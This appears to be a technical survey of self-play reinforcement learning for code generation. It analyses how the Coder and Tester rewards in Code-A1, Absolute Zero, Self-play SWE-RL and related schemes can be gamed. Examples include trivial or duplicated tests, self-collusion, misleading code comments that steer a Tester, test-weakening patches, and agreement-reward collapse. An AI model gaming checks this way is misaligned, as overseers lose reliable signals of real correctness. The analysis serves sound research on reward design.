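Rewards for whole suites can also favour repetition. UTRL's validity reward doesn't require the tests in a suite to be different. As the formula is written, a suite of the minimum size τ could earn the full validity reward with τ copies of one easy test.

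Code-A1 requires exactly five tests and treats repeats within a suite as invalid, but this deters repetition less than it appears to. Suppose the Tester has one test that the program fails. If it submits five copies, only one is valid, so V = 0.2, P_new = 0 and the reward at α = 0.5 is 0.6. Submitting one copy with four easy, correct tests also earns 0.6, because V = 1 and P_new = 0.8. Once the task has stored tests, difficulty counts for half as much and the varied suite earns 0.2 more than the repeated one.

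### Bugs that return

Suppose the Coder has learned from T2 to write program A instead of B. T2 no longer makes any program fail, so the Tester earns more reward by testing other inputs. If the new tests don't expose B's bug, the Coder can return to writing B. Both models can keep earning rewards in this cycle without making lasting progress.

A high pass rate on new tests combined with failures on old ones is the warning sign of forgotten bugs. Code-A1 uses a Mistake Book to counter this. Removing it lowered the HumanEval+ score from 72.69 to 69.66, a loss of about a third of the improvement over the untrained model. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the difference is about five problems. The BigCodeBench score also fell, by 1.1 points, while the MBPP+ score rose by 0.6.

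These scores suggest that the Mistake Book helps, but they don't show that old bugs returned without it. Direct evidence would be a test that the Coder fails, then passes, then fails again. Code-A1 visits each task only about three times, so one such cycle would take all of them. Once the Mistake Book has deleted a test, the Tester has to rediscover the bug if it returns.

The Mistake Book also encourages the Tester to write trivial tests. With stored tests, the demanding suite's lead over the trivial one shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. The trivial suite's advantage among the three suites rises from −0.27 to +0.39, so training makes the Tester more likely to produce it. The ablation is consistent with a small effect of this kind, because the Tester trained with the Mistake Book was slightly more accurate but caught slightly fewer altered programs than the one trained without it.

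### Did Code-A1 reach an equilibrium?

Wang and colleagues write that the Coder and Tester eventually "reach an equilibrium" in which only genuine gains in ability bring further improvement. In game theory, an equilibrium is a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Their main evidence is that the numbers of tests entering and leaving the Mistake Book at each step converge towards the end of training.

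Converging curves show that the Mistake Book has stopped growing quickly, but they would also converge if the same bugs kept disappearing and returning. Wang and colleagues point to a surge in bug fixes after step 38. Some increase is inevitable at that point, because tasks start to repeat and stored tests can leave the book for the first time. The run lasts 111 steps, so only about 73 show the Mistake Book in operation.

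A more direct check would be to freeze the Coder and continue training the Tester, then do the reverse. If either model's reward rose substantially, the pair was not at an equilibrium. Testing late programs with early Testers, and early programs with late Testers, would help reveal cycles. Code-A1 asserts an equilibrium, but its published experiments include neither check and show only that both models improved during a short run.

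The reward also does little to keep the Tester writing demanding tests. When the program is correct and there are no stored tests, every fully valid suite earns 0.5, whether it is trivial or thorough. The Coder has no incentive to abandon correct code then, but a Tester that drifts towards easy tests may miss new mistakes.

### Collapse in longer runs

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured collapse more clearly in a related form of self-play. In *Survive or Collapse*, they trained a 4B model to propose Python programs with inputs and to predict their outputs. The prediction role resembles a Tester working out an expected output, except that it sees the program that defines the answer. One reward compared the prediction with the program's actual output. Another scored each prediction in a group of 16 by the share of the group that agreed with it.

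In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy started at about 14% and reached 67–71% with the filter under either reward. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under both rewards, for different reasons:

- With the agreement reward, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, the average reward was near 1 and accuracy near 0. Once all 16 predictions agreed, the rewards provided no further update.
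- With the reward for correct outputs, the training data filled with programs whose outputs depended on unpredictable set ordering, the display of decimal numbers or side effects. Even a capable model could not reliably predict the answers, so these tasks resembled impossible tests.

Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every accepted program has exactly one output. The agreement reward still caused a collapse without the filter, but the reward for correct outputs kept accuracy near its starting level. This supports the explanation that ambiguous programs caused the second kind of collapse.

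In Python, they also varied how many invalid tasks the filter let through, using the agreement reward. At 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out tasks hardly changed. At 40%, accuracy on held-out output prediction, the skill that training was supposed to improve, fell to 0.4%. This collapse didn't show in the average over several kinds of tasks, which was still slightly above its starting level.

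A strict filter doesn't guarantee continued progress either. In one run, the model learned rapidly for about 160 steps, slowed as it reused old tasks, and stagnated after about 440 steps. Late in another strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of newly proposed tasks entered the training data.

Damage can also take a long time to appear. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of invalid tasks. The model performed about as well as in the strictly filtered run until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 42%, compared with 67%. Such a delayed decline might not appear in a run as short as Code-A1's. The step counts are not directly comparable, however, because Pu and colleagues used eight prompts per role at each step and Code-A1 used 256 tasks.

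## One model in both roles, or two models

In the self-play runs that collapsed, a single 4B model wrote both the code and the tests, as the models in CURE and Sol-Ver do. UTRL and Code-A1 train a separate Coder and Tester. Using one model takes fewer resources, and each role can benefit from what the other learns, but training for one role can interfere with the other. In the Code-A1 paper, Wang and colleagues also object that a model that tests its own programs has an incentive to write tests those programs will pass, which they call self-collusion.

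### What a single model saves

Training two models takes two sets of weights, gradients and optimizer state. For *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) had to build a training system that gives each model its own pool of GPUs, because most existing systems could train only one model at a time. A compromise that needs less memory is to freeze one base model and train a small adapter for each role, as in *ACE*. The adapter in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) has 29.9 million weights, compared with 3.1 billion in the full model, so a second adapter would increase the number of weights by about 1%.

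Both roles also need some of the same skills, since each has to work out from the description what a correct program does. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared a shared adapter with separate adapters for two roles, one that searches for information and one that writes the answer. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, possibly because each role learned from the other's examples. The separate adapters later overtook it and kept extending their lead.

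A shared model can also help the Tester keep up with the Coder. In UTRL, the Tester stays fixed for a whole pass through the dataset while the Coder improves, whereas in CURE every update to the Coder also changes the Tester. These changes don't always improve the Tester, since the model's tests became no more accurate in CURE's Coder-only run.

### Interference between the roles

Zhao and colleagues directly compare using one model as both Coder and Tester with using a separate model for each role. The Coder writes a program and the Tester writes tests, then both revise their work for up to four turns until they agree. The Coder's reward depends on ground-truth tests, and the Tester's depends partly on whether a reference program passes its tests. Both also receive a team reward for the program's results on the ground-truth tests. Neither role gains when the other fails, so the comparison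 measures interference between the roles without an adversarial reward. The table shows the average score on LiveCodeBench, APPS and CodeContests, three sets of programming problems.

| Model | Untrained pair | One shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.1% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0% | 31.4% | 32.6% |

Separate models scored 2.4 points higher than one shared model at 1.7B and 1.2 points higher at 8B. (The paper's text gives the first gain as 3.05 points, which doesn't match its table.) On one mathematics benchmark, where the two roles overlap more, the shared 1.7B model scored higher, at 39.6% against 35.2%.

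Batjargal and Tomuro studied a shared adapter by training a 3B model on 311 short Python problems, once with GRPO alone and once with extra fine-tuning on choosing between two programs and repairing failed ones. After five iterations, the model trained on the extra tasks had about 34 times the KL divergence from the original model that the GRPO-only model had. It solved 77.1% of HumanEval problems, while the GRPO-only and untrained models each solved 79.6%. One iteration later, its pass rate on the training problems peaked at 69.6%, but its HumanEval score was still only 77.4%.

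The extra tasks didn't affect the rewards for the programs. If the extra tasks had been used to train a separate adapter, the Coder would have learned much as it did in the GRPO-only run, so the comparison is a fair test of sharing. However, the 2.6-point gap is only about four HumanEval problems, each condition was run only once, and neither extra task involved writing tests.

Some interference comes from how the trainer weights the two roles. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained groups of roles on mathematics and code, with either one adapter for all roles or one per role. Their trainer averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so if a program has 400 tokens and a test has 40, each test token gets ten times the weight of a program token. In the shared adapters, the roles with short outputs had a disproportionate effect on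 the update, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. Reweighting the roles let the shared adapter learn as fast as the separate ones and reach the same peak accuracy. Accuracy later declined in both arrangements, so neither was stable in long runs.

### Adding the two rewards

The collusion argument treats the model as maximising the sum of both roles' rewards. Suppose the Coder's reward is P, the share of tests its program passes, and the Tester's is 1 − P. The game is zero-sum in the sense that one role gains exactly what the other loses, so the rewards always add up to 1. A model maximising that sum has no reason to prefer a correct program to a wrong one, or a demanding test to an easy one. Its best behaviour then depends entirely on any other terms in the rewards.

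Code-A1's Tester has such a term, because it also earns a reward for validity, V. With one program, one suite and no stored tests, the sum is

$$R_C + R_T = P + \alpha V + (1-\alpha)(1-P) = (1-\alpha) + \alpha(P+V)$$

For any α above zero, the sum is highest when all the tests are valid and the program passes them. In the "at most n" task, T1 misses program B's mistake and T2 exposes it. At α = 0.5, suites with a single test give the following rewards:

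| Program | Test | Coder's reward | Tester's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | T1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A (correct) | T2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B (wrong) | T1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B (wrong) | T2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the program is B, the Tester's own reward is higher for T2, but the sum is higher for T1. Wang and colleagues describe this effect when they write that "passing code offsets penalties for weak testing". A correct program with a demanding test and a wrong program with an easy test both earn a sum of 1.5, but the second combination may be easier to produce.

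The Mistake Book, Code-A1's store of failed tests, weakens this incentive. Once a task has stored tests, P_new counts for α/2 in the sum instead of α. The share of stored tests passed counts for 1 − α/2, or 0.75 at α = 0.5, so repeating an old bug lowers the sum considerably.

### What GRPO does with the two rewards

GRPO doesn't have to add the two rewards. It can compare programs only with other programs and tests only with other tests, even when one model writes both. For a task q, a program c and a test t, the main part of the update is then

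$$A_C\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c\mid q) + A_T\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t\mid q,c)$$

Here θ stands for the shared weights, and ∇ gives the direction of change that makes an output more probable. A_C is the program's advantage over other programs, and A_T is the test's advantage over other tests. A black-box Tester writes t from q alone.

Suppose the Tester has written tests T1 and T2 for program B. Their rewards are 0.5 and 1, so their advantages are −1 and +1, and training makes T2 more probable. B's reward doesn't enter this comparison. The two terms of the update don't cancel just because the rewards are opposed, since they concern different outputs for different prompts. They can still conflict because they change the same weights.

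The cancellation would occur if the trainer gave both roles the summed reward. In the zero-sum game, every program and test would earn 1, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. In Code-A1's game, T1 would get the positive advantage.

In CURE, Wang and colleagues normalise each role's rewards separately. Zhao and colleagues group attempts by role and turn, even when one model plays both roles. When they trained the 8B pair using ordinary GRPO without this grouping, its average coding score fell from 30.0% to 24.9%.

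Even with two models, the Coder can indirectly make its tests easier if the Tester can read its program. In Code-A1, the Coder's reward depends on tests written in response to its program, so a wrong program could earn a higher reward by including a misleading comment that steers the Tester towards inputs the program handles correctly. The Tester's own reward counteracts this. Code-A1's Tester also converged on trivial tests at α = 1, even though it shared no weights with the Coder.

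### Self-play SWE-RL: one model plants and repairs bugs

Meta's Self-play SWE-RL, from December 2025, is a larger contest between two roles of one model. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes how a 32B model plants bugs in real code repositories and then learns to repair them:

1. In the bug-writing role, the model explores a repository and finds out how to run its tests. It writes one patch that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage.
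2. The trainer checks that the selected tests pass on the original code, that some fail after the first patch, and that every changed file contributes to the failures.
3. In the repair role, the model receives the broken code and the reverse of the test-weakening patch, which shows what the repaired code must do.
4. The trainer restores the original test files and runs them. A repair earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. Failed repairs can become new bugs for the model to fix.

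The original repository serves as the reference, so the model can't earn a reward for a repair just by weakening the tests. The trainer also deletes the repository's history, where the model could otherwise find the original code.

Let s be the share of repair attempts that succeed. A valid bug earns 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and others fail, and −0.8 if all succeed or all fail. The average repair reward is 2s − 1. With eight attempts per bug, the rewards are as follows:

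| Successful repairs | Bug-writing reward | Average repair reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | −0.8 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.775 | −0.75 | 0.025 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.575 | 0.75 | 0.175 |
| 8 of 8 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The bug-writing role gets its highest reward when one repair attempt in eight succeeds. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the two roles' rewards nearly cancel and sum to 0.2s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. A model that maximised this sum would therefore plant bugs it could always repair. As in Code-A1, maximising the sum encourages the opposite behaviour to maximising each role's reward separately.

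Training the model in both roles raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. Training only the bug-writing role made the model worse. Training only the repair role, on bugs from earlier self-play runs, helped less than training both. This suggests that it helps if the bugs keep changing as the model does, but the single model was not compared with two separate models.

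The analysis in the paper's appendix also shows that opposing rewards can fail without any collusion. With eight attempts per bug, the bug-writing role's expected reward is highest when about 20% of repairs succeed. If it could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, it would get that maximum whatever the repair role did, and the repair role would learn nothing. Banning random tests wouldn't be enough, because a test could compute a seemingly random result from the text of the repaired code. Less drastically, the bug-writing role could keep making one narrow kind of problem harder. The paper recommends basing the bugs on varied real code and not letting the bug-writing role drift far from its initial instructions. Two separate models would need the same precautions.

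### Hiding the program from the Tester

White-box access makes it easier to write tests that a particular faulty program will pass. With program B in the prompt, the Tester can use the fact that B counts only values strictly below n to choose n = 6, which isn't in the list, and avoid n = 5. A black-box Tester has to choose n without the code, but it can still write tests that almost any program passes, such as one with an empty list. Hiding the code therefore makes it harder to write tests that a faulty program passes, but doesn't remove the incentive to write them.

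Access to the program matters even more when only agreement is rewarded. A white-box Tester could work out what the program returns and use that as the expected output. For B and n = 5, this gives T3, which wrongly expects 1. The program would pass, and a trainer without a reference program or ground-truth tests couldn't detect the error. Sol-Ver leaves the program out of its test prompts, as do CURE and *ACE*, which both use ground-truth tests.

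Black-box testing also requires generating fewer test suites, because the trainer can run each suite on every program. In Code-A1's single-model baseline, eight programs and eight test suites give 64 combinations, whereas the white-box Tester has to write 64 suites per task.

Black-box tests can't target a mistake that is visible only in the code, so *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) extends CURE's approach with an "Auditor" that reads the candidate program before writing tests and a "Fixer" that repairs the program.

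### Code-A1's comparison of one and two models

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with a single-model version and with GRPO training on the tests supplied with the data. The scores are averages over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

| Size of each model | Untrained | Supplied tests | One model | Two models (Code-A1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
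| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Two models scored higher at every size, by 1.07, 1.48 and 0.33 points. The comparison changes two things at once, however, because the single model writes tests without seeing the programs and Code-A1's Tester sees them. An ablation with the 1.5B models helps to separate the effects. Hiding the programs from Code-A1's separate Tester lowered the Coder's HumanEval+ score from 72.69 to 68.66. The averages over all three benchmarks were as follows:

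| Average coding score, 1.5B | Tester doesn't see the program | Tester sees the program |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 55.88 | not trained |
| Two models | 55.00 | 56.95 |

When the Tester couldn't read the code, two models scored 0.88 points lower than one. Using separate models didn't help by itself in this experiment, and Code-A1 outperformed the single model only when its Tester could read the programs. The gaps are small, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so the lower score could be due to chance.

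The test-writing results don't quite fit the paper's explanation either. Wang and colleagues expect white-box training to produce tests better at exposing faults, but with five samples, the single model's tests caught more of the deliberately altered programs at all three model sizes (for example, 55.57% against 53.14% at 7B). Code-A1's tests were more accurate, which gave it a slightly higher combined score.

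The table has no result for a white-box single model, which would test the collusion argument. Code-A1 never trains one; its appendix states that the single model could read only the task description. Wang and colleagues argue that a white-box single model would collude, but they don't measure it. Zhao and colleagues come closer with a shared model whose prompts include the previous program from the second turn onwards. It improved on the untrained pair, but its Tester had no adversarial reward for collusion to offset.

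One could test this directly by training the missing version and then giving it equally faulty programs, some its own and some from another model. If it caught fewer faults in its own programs, and the gap had grown during training, that would be evidence of collusion. A second run with the summed reward would show whether the way the trainer assigns rewards is responsible.

Code-A1's Coder and Tester have separate weights, but both start from the same checkpoint, as UTRL's two models do. Separate updates keep the training of one model from changing the other's weights, but both can still inherit the same mistakes from that checkpoint.

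## Where a test's expected output comes from

A Coder and a Tester can make the same mistake even if they have separate weights, so how far a trainer can trust an expected output depends largely on where it comes from. A model can predict the output, a program can compute it, or the training scheme can work without one.

| Source of the expected output | What goes in | What it guarantees | Cost | Errors that survive |
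|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | Task description, input | Nothing | One response per test | Misreadings and slips in the calculation |
| Majority vote | The same, sampled several times | The most frequent answer | Several responses per test | Errors that most samples share |
| Reference program from the data | A supplied solution, input | What that solution returns | A solution for every task | The solution's bugs and arbitrary choices |
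| Program the model wrote | The model's program, input | What that program returns | One program for many tests | The program's bugs and misreadings |
| None (crashes only) | Input | That a crash really happened | Execution only | Wrong answers from programs that finish normally |

### Predicting the output

A Tester that predicts outputs directly needs only the task description and an input, so it can write tests for tasks that nobody has solved. But it can misunderstand the task or make a mistake in the calculation. For example, T3's expected output of 1 for n = 5 could come from reading "at most n" as "below n" or from miscounting.

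Sometimes a test fails because the description is flawed. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark for test suites that coding agents write from specifications, sorts failed tests by cause. Some fail because the agent misread a sentence, required an exact value that the specification leaves open, or wrote a test that depends on timing. Others fail because the specification is ambiguous or contradicts the reference program. A better Tester can avoid misreadings, but it still has to guess what an ambiguous sentence means.

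A majority vote, as in Sol-Ver, corrects errors that vary between samples but keeps errors that most samples share. Suppose the model gives one of two answers for an input, one right and one wrong, and the vote uses five independent samples. If each sample is right 60% of the time, the vote is right 68% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, because the model usually misreads the task, the vote is right 32% of the time. With more samples, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches 0%.

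Lin and colleagues measured how much written reasoning and voting helped Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP. A correct program passed 37.6% of the tests in an average set with plain prediction, 39.6% with written reasoning, 42.4% with voting, and 47.6% with both. With both, 31.4% of the test sets were entirely correct. If errors were independent, sets of just two tests would be entirely correct only about 23% of the time, and larger sets less often. The errors therefore cluster in certain problems, as one would expect if the model misread those problems or couldn't solve them.

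### Running a solution from the data

The trainer can instead run a solution supplied with the data, as Code-A1 does to correct wrong predictions. This takes little compute, but the data must include a solution for every task.

Running a reference solution on a test's input establishes what that solution returns. Liang and colleagues point out that treating this as the correct output assumes that the solution meets the requirement and that the test ignores incidental behaviour. They give the example of sorting items when some have equal keys. If the task doesn't specify the order of tied items, several results are correct. The reference solution returns one of them, and a test that accepts only that result fails correct programs that return another.

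Inputs that the task rules out cause a similar problem. Suppose the "at most n" task promises a sorted list, so the reference program uses binary search. Given the unsorted list [9, 2, 5, 5] and n = 5, the search returns 4, although only three values are at most 5. Program A, which checks every value, returns 3 and fails the test. The validation step that Wang and colleagues describe for Code-A1 would keep this test because the call runs without an error.

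### Running a program that the model wrote

If the data contain no solution, the model can write the reference program itself. That program can supply expected outputs for any number of inputs, whereas with direct prediction the model must work out each output separately. Running the program also avoids the model's occasional arithmetic slips. But if the model misread the problem or introduced a bug, the program gives a wrong expected output for every input that triggers the error.

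Lin and colleagues' figures for the untrained Llama model allow a rough comparison with prediction:

| Source of the output | Individual outputs correct | Whole test set correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 37.6% | 18.6% |
| Prediction with reasoning and voting | 47.6% | 31.4% |
| A program the model wrote | 44.2% | 38.6% |

The model's programs got every output right in more sets than the voted predictions did, but they got slightly fewer individual outputs right. The comparison isn't exact, because the programs ran on the benchmark's tests and the predictions were for inputs the model chose. It also counts a crash as a wrong output, whereas a trainer would discard a program that crashed. Still, for this model, running a program didn't produce much more reliable outputs than voting did.

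A faulty program can also affect the outputs the model predicts. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) compared tests models wrote after faulty code with tests they wrote independently. The tests written after faulty code often repeated its faults and detected 14% of faults, significantly fewer than the independent tests.

Hiding the code may not remove this dependence. Liang and colleagues note that if a model writes a description from buggy code and the Tester sees only the description, the test still derives from the code. They also warn against repairing a failed test by replacing its expected output with whatever the program under test returned. Code-A1 also replaces expected outputs, but it takes the new values from the supplied solution. If the trainer took T2's expected output from program B instead, it would change from 3 to 1, and the test would no longer expose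 B's mistake.

### How Absolute Zero creates tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, build a complete training scheme on model-written programs. A single model proposes tasks and solves them. It starts without any task data except one trivial program that returns its input. The basic task is to predict a program's output:

1. As proposer, the model sees some earlier examples and writes a new program and an input for it.
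2. The trainer runs the program on the input. It rejects the task if the program causes an error, returns nothing or uses a banned package that could damage the system.
3. The trainer runs the program again and rejects the task if the two outputs differ. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer.
4. As solver, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output. It earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a response in the wrong format.

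Comparing the outputs of two runs is a weak check for randomness. A program that returns one value 90% of the time and another value otherwise will give matching outputs 82% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save compute. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, a filter that also compared two outputs prevented the collapse that occurred without it.

Absolute Zero has two other kinds of task. In one, the solver sees a program and an output and must find an input that produces it. The trainer runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that works, even if it differs from the proposer's. In the other, the solver writes a program from examples of inputs and outputs.

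The proposer's reward depends on how difficult the task is for the current solver. The solver attempts the task several times, and r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed. For a valid task, the proposer earns

$$r_{\mathrm{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875, four successes earn 0.5 and seven earn 0.125. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but the formula gives its highest reward to the hardest task that the solver manages at all. The proposer can't aim for exactly one success, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward over n attempts is

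$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

The second term accounts for the chance that every attempt fails and the proposer gets no reward. For eight attempts, the expected reward is highest at p ≈ 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

Training raised a 7B coding model's average on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%. Training the proposer as well as the solver made only a small difference. In an ablation with the general 7B model, training both roles gave averages of 55.2% in coding and 38.4% in mathematics, compared with 54.8% and 36.0% when only the solver was trained.

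### What a program does and what a task means

When the task is to predict what a program returns, running the program gives the correct answer by definition. Suppose the proposer writes program B, which counts the values strictly below n. For the list [2, 5, 5, 9] and n = 5, it returns 1, so 1 is the correct answer. B has no bug here, because no separate statement describes what it should do.

Now suppose the task is the written instruction "count the values that are at most n", and B is the model's attempt at a reference program. B still runs safely and returns 1 every time, but the correct answer is now 3. A trainer that uses B's output as the expected output produces the test T3, which the correct program A fails and B passes.

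| Task | Correct output for n = 5 | Output from running B | Is B's output a valid answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what program B returns | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Count the values below n | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Count the values that are at most n | 3 | 1 | no |

Running a program shows what it does, but can't prove that it does what the task describes, because the run doesn't use the description. Running B again would only confirm that it returns 1.

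In Absolute Zero's program-writing tasks, the proposer receives an existing program and writes several inputs and a message to help the solver work out what the program does. The message can be a plain description or a coding question. The trainer runs the program on the inputs to check them and to get the expected outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and its own program must give the right outputs for the other half. Zhao and colleagues "do not impose any constraints" on the message, so it may not match what the original program does.

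If the program is B and the message is "count the values that are at most n", a solver that follows the message writes A. It fails if any hidden input has an n that appears in the list. A solver that ignores the message and works from the visible examples can still pass if they reveal the pattern.

The proposer's reward could even favour misleading messages. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed with an accurate message, giving the proposer a reward of 0.125. A misleading message that cuts this to two successes would raise the reward to 0.75. The input-output pairs limit the damage because they show what the program does. However, the solver may learn to trust examples over words, which is unsuitable for a Coder that gets only a description.

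Despite this gap, the program-writing tasks were useful. Without them, the general 7B model's coding average fell from 55.2% to 54.2%, and its mathematics average from 38.4% to 33.3%. In a separate experiment, removing comments and documentation from the proposed programs significantly reduced performance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this text gives the solver hints that make otherwise impossible tasks solvable. A misleading comment can make an output-prediction task harder, but it can't make the expected output wrong.

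The gap also appears outside training. In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, Yang (2026) studied a model that wrote plans, programs and tests for 30 data-table tasks. Across the study's pipelines, the number of tasks on which a program passed its own tests rose from 22 to 30, yet no program's output matched the stored reference. Faulty references explain little of this, since rerunning the reference queries reproduced the stored output for 28 tasks. Some tests used the table structure that the program defined, and others repeated its incorrect logic. The study used only one model and one main attempt per task, so it can't show how common such failures are. Its strict comparison may also reject tables that differ from the reference only in layout.

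### Doing without an expected output

ACE's crash signal keeps false expected outputs out of the reward, but it misses programs like B that finish normally with a wrong answer. Fuzzing, an older technique that tries large numbers of unusual inputs, has the same limitation. Liang and colleagues note that fuzzing relies on external signs of failure, such as crashes or disagreement between implementations.

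A property check tests more than whether the code crashes, but it doesn't need an exact expected output. For the sorting task, a test could check that the result is in order, contains the same items as the input and leaves the original list unchanged. Such a test accepts any valid order for tied items.

Other checks compare the results of several runs. In the "at most n" task, raising n should never lower the count. A, B and C all satisfy this, so the check catches neither wrong program. A stricter check requires the count to equal the length of the list when n is the list's largest value. For n = 9, A and C return 4 and B returns 3, so this check exposes B. However, a Tester that reads "at most n" as "below n" would instead require the count to be less than the length, which B satisfies and A doesn't.

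### Formal verification in Propose, Solve, Verify

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces unit tests with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a specification for every permitted input. The specification consists of preconditions, which define the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postconditions are that no number in the list exceeds the result and that some number in the list equals it. Without the second postcondition, a program could satisfy the specification by always returning the largest number the computer can represent.

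The scheme uses Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Verus turns the program and specification into logical statements, which an automated solver then tries to prove. The model often has to help by writing extra proof code, such as a condition that stays true throughout a loop. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The solver, a 3B model, makes ten attempts at each specification.
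2. Verus checks every attempt.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on the verified programs, with at most one for each specification.
4. The proposer sees examples labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success rate, and writes new specifications at requested levels of difficulty.

A unit-test suite can accept a wrong program because it checks only some inputs. Verus instead errs by rejecting some correct programs, because it can't complete every valid proof. Wilf and colleagues fine-tune only on accepted programs because GRPO could give a negative advantage to a correct program that Verus failed to verify.

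To measure the value of verification, Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its attempts, whether or not Verus accepted them. The table shows how often a single attempt produced a verified program, averaged over five runs. The seed tasks came from Dafny2Verus, and the other two benchmarks are versions of MBPP and HumanEval with formal specifications.

| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
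|---|---|---|---|
| Verified programs for the seed tasks only | 34.46% | 10.99% | 10.99% |
| Proposed tasks, without verification | 31.82% | 11.31% | 7.75% |
| Proposed tasks, with verification | 65.63% | 25.25% | 16.18% |

Removing verification cut the success rate by more than half on all three benchmarks. Without it, the new tasks gave little or no benefit over training on the seed tasks alone, and the result on HumanEval was worse.

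This is strong evidence for filtering the solver's attempts, but it doesn't show that formal verification works better than unit tests, because the ablation used no filter. Also, some of the rejected attempts may have been correct programs with inadequate proofs. Training on them would lower the score even if it didn't make the program logic worse.

### The specification as the point of failure

A verified program is correct only relative to its specification. Wilf and colleagues' proposer writes specifications without a separate description, so during training the specification defines the task, just as the program does when Absolute Zero's solver predicts an output. When a model has to translate a written description into a specification, the two may not match, and a program that meets the specification may still not fit the description.

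For the "at most n" task, the model might write a specification that requires the result to equal the number of values less than n, rather than less than or equal to n. Verus could then prove program B correct for every list and every n, and would reject A. This mistake affects every input where n appears in the list, while a false unit test affects only one input. A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that the result lie between zero and the length of the list, A, B and C all satisfy it.

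Before the solver attempts a proposed specification, Wilf and colleagues check that it is well formed. They give Verus the specification with a placeholder for the program and tell it not to verify the placeholder. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. Without this check, the solver needed 2.1 times as much compute and performed no better. The check can't detect a misreading, because there is no description to compare the specification with. It can also miss contradictory preconditions, such as requiring a number to be both above and below zero. No input meets them, so every program satisfies the specification and could enter the training data.

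*CodeSpecBench* (2026) tests models on writing executable specifications. Some of the specifications they wrote were too strict and rejected legitimate outputs, which a syntax check doesn't catch, and others depended on a program's internal details. Syntax errors made up 26.4% of a DeepSeek model's errors but only 2.7% of a Claude model's, which were mostly in specification design and dependency handling.

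Writing the specification and the tests together doesn't ensure that they match. In a pilot for *When Requirements Interact* (2026), which generates long coding tasks this way, 50.5% of the tasks had tests that accepted wrong solutions, 13.9% had tests that rejected valid ones, and 9.6% had both faults. These mismatches appeared only when programs ran against the requirements. A review model then compared the runs with the test results, and a repair model revised either the task request or the tests before new attempts.

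## When the code and the tests share a misreading

In the running example, program B and test T3 are both written as if "at most n" meant "below n", so B passes T3 and the trainer records agreement instead of a fault. Whether training then favours the correct program A or the incorrect program B depends on how many of the tests contain the same error.

### When the misread program earns more

Suppose the Coder writes only programs like A and programs like B. They give different outputs only when n appears in the list, so a test with such an input is an exposing test. Let t be the share of generated tests that are exposing, and b the share of those exposing tests whose expected output follows the misreading. Assume that all other tests have correct expected outputs. The correct program fails only the exposing tests written under the misreading, and the misread program fails only the other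 exposing tests:

$$P_{\mathrm{correct}} = 1 - tb, \qquad P_{\mathrm{misread}} = 1 - t(1-b)$$

$$P_{\mathrm{correct}} - P_{\mathrm{misread}} = t(1-2b)$$

The misreading earns more reward than the correct reading once b exceeds one half. The share of exposing tests affects the size of this difference but not its direction.

With t = 0.3 and b = 0.8, 70% of the tests don't distinguish the two programs, 6% correctly fail the misread program, and 24% check for the misread output. The misread program passes 94% of the tests and the correct one passes 76%. Test accuracy is also 76%, because the correct program passes exactly the tests that are correct.

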